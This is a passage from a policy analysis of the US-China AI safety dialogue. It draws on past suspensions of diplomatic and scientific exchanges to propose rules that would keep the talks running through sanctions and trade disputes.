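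Both explanations may also overstate AI's role. The AI dialogue may have survived because the whole relationship was improving. Trump and Xi had many reasons to keep their officials talking. They were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time that year, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia. Military talks also continued, and command-level contacts resumed after a two-year freeze, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*.

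On present evidence, restraint and the leaders' wish to meet explain more than separation does. The following evidence could change that judgement:

- The targets and dates of the Treasury sanctions. These would show whether the talks had already survived a penalty of that kind.
- A firm account of the November round. A meeting held on time after the chip rule would support separation. A cancellation that Beijing blamed on the rule would count heavily against it.
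- What happens after sanctions on a leading laboratory. If the next round still met on its planned date with its technical staff present, separation would have passed a real test.
- What happens if the trade truce lapses. If tariffs return and AI specialists keep meeting, the dialogue no longer depends on good relations over trade.
- Records of why Washington delayed the listings. Officials may have wanted to protect the AI talks, or only the wider trade negotiations.

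### Earlier cases

#### The suspensions of 2022 and 2024

China's response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 is the clearest case of one side linking cooperation to an unrelated dispute. Beijing cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact, including talks on climate change, drugs and military safety at sea. It seems to have chosen subjects on which Washington wanted its help, and AI safety could easily be on a future list.

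The suspended contacts resumed at different times. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. The maritime safety talks, which rest on an agreement signed in 1998, did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. For those 20 months, officers went without their regular meeting to review dangerous encounters. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The increase began before the suspension, but the suspension removed one way of dealing with it.

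In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on General Li Shangfu over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons. After he became defence minister in 2023, China refused a meeting between him and the American defence secretary while the sanctions remained. Before penalising an official, a government should consider whether it may need to negotiate with that person later.

In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. The State Department complained that Beijing was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. Four months later, Biden and Xi still agreed on the principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their experts were not meeting to work out the details.

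#### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with Chinese counterparts, including staff of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They worked on protecting nuclear material from theft and verifying arms agreements. The Commerce Department put the academy on the Entity List in 1997, but exchanges between the two countries' laboratories continued into 1998. A listing does not have to end technical contact, at least when both governments still want it.

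Espionage accusations did more damage. In May 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing information about America's most advanced nuclear warheads. The exchanges ended amid these charges, and cooperation on securing nuclear material took several years to revive. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, also in May 1999, added to the strain, and China suspended other talks in response.

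The best-known theft alleged in the Cox Report, of information about the W-88 warhead, predated the exchanges. Prosecutors also did not prove the suspicion of spying against Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the affair. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret data, and they dropped the other 58. The exchanges suffered anyway, because few politicians wanted to defend meetings between weapons scientists during a spy scandal. American officials who run AI talks should expect similar pressure after an accusation, and should be able to show exactly what their delegates disclosed.

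#### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Security talks can continue during a quarrel over illegal technology sales. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The sales broke rules that Western countries had agreed on to keep such equipment from Moscow. After the sales became public in 1987, the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the companies. Congress settled on narrower penalties the following year.

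Reagan and Gorbachev signed their missile treaty in December 1987, between the Senate vote and the final penalties. The penalties fell on the Japanese and Norwegian sellers rather than the Soviet buyers, so the affair was only a mild test of the treaty. Still, it suggests that Washington can punish suppliers without giving the other government much reason to leave the talks. The nearest equivalents to those sellers today are chip smugglers and resellers of false accounts. Penalties on Moonshot or DeepSeek would be a much harder test, because Beijing wants those companies to succeed.

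### Working rules

These cases suggest five precautions. Each would make it harder for a government to stop the talks by accident or in anger, though none can force it to keep talking.

#### Different officials

The people who run the safety talks should not also negotiate tariffs or decide on penalties. Bessent and He could stay in overall charge and leave the meetings to officials responsible for testing models and handling incidents. Separating these roles takes some care on the American side, because the federal testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List, and the head of the White House science office made the accusation against Moonshot. A separate team inside one of these bodies may be the best that Washington can manage.

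Such a team may have too little authority. If its members can't get a decision from a minister, the other side will take its questions back to the trade negotiators. The presidents can also link the safety talks to trade again in a single phone call.

#### Fixed dates

Meetings become routine when both sides agree on a calendar a year ahead. The American and Chinese navies and air forces have held maritime safety talks twice a year since 2024, and in Shanghai in November they agreed on their topics for 2027. The AI dialogue has only had target months for its meetings, so outsiders can't tell whether a missed meeting was cancelled or delayed.

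Fixed dates also make it easier for a government to show anger by canceling the next meeting, which will attract more attention than a quiet delay would. The two sides can reduce this risk by keeping technical meetings small and away from summits. They should also agree that a missed meeting moves automatically to a date within 60 days. Even then, a government may attend every meeting but send people who have nothing substantive to say.

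#### Advance notice of penalties

Before Washington announces a penalty, it should tell Beijing which companies the penalty covers and why, and confirm that the safety talks will continue. Chinese officials can then prepare a response instead of hearing the news from reporters on the morning of a meeting. Beijing should give Washington the same notice before it restricts foreign access to Chinese models.

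Too much notice would defeat the purpose of sanctions and export controls. A company that learned of blocking sanctions a week early could move its money, and one that expected a chip rule could rush its orders. For these measures, Washington should notify Beijing after the order has taken legal effect but a few hours before publishing it. Beijing may also treat any notice as an invitation to bargain, which Washington could avoid by waiting until the decision is final.

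#### A minimum contact

The two governments should name one channel that neither will suspend, and the incident desk is the obvious choice. Both could promise to keep acknowledging urgent notices and answering test messages, even if they cancel all their meetings. This takes little effort, and a government would have trouble explaining to its public why it had stopped listening for warnings.

The promise to keep talks going may still fail when it is most needed. The maritime talks existed to prevent accidents, and China suspended them anyway. Beijing may even see a contact that Washington calls indispensable as the most effective one to withhold. A written promise from both presidents would be politically harder to break, but such texts can be hard to finish, as the two militaries' slow progress on their own memorandum shows. The Korea Times, republishing the South China Morning Post, attributes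 that delay partly to disagreement within the US administration.

#### Written grounds for suspension and return

The rules of the dialogue should state what justifies suspending it. Suitable grounds would be abuses of the dialogue itself, such as publishing a confidential notice or using a meeting to recruit spies. A government that suspends the dialogue should say in writing what happened, which meetings will stop and what would allow them to resume. The suspension could end after 90 days unless that government renewed it.

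In 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the United States had to respect China's core interests and create the right conditions before arms-control talks could continue. American negotiators could not have told when they had met those conditions. A specific demand, such as returning a document and excluding the delegate who copied it, would be much easier to satisfy.

A government can get around written grounds for suspending the talks by delaying visas or saying its experts are too busy to travel, so the rules should treat two missed meetings in a row as a suspension that needs an explanation. An agreement between the two governments would also not bind the US Congress, which could forbid spending on the talks, as it did with NASA's cooperation with China. Officials who want the dialogue to last should brief the relevant committees before a dispute begins and tell them what the American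 delegation has refused to disclose.
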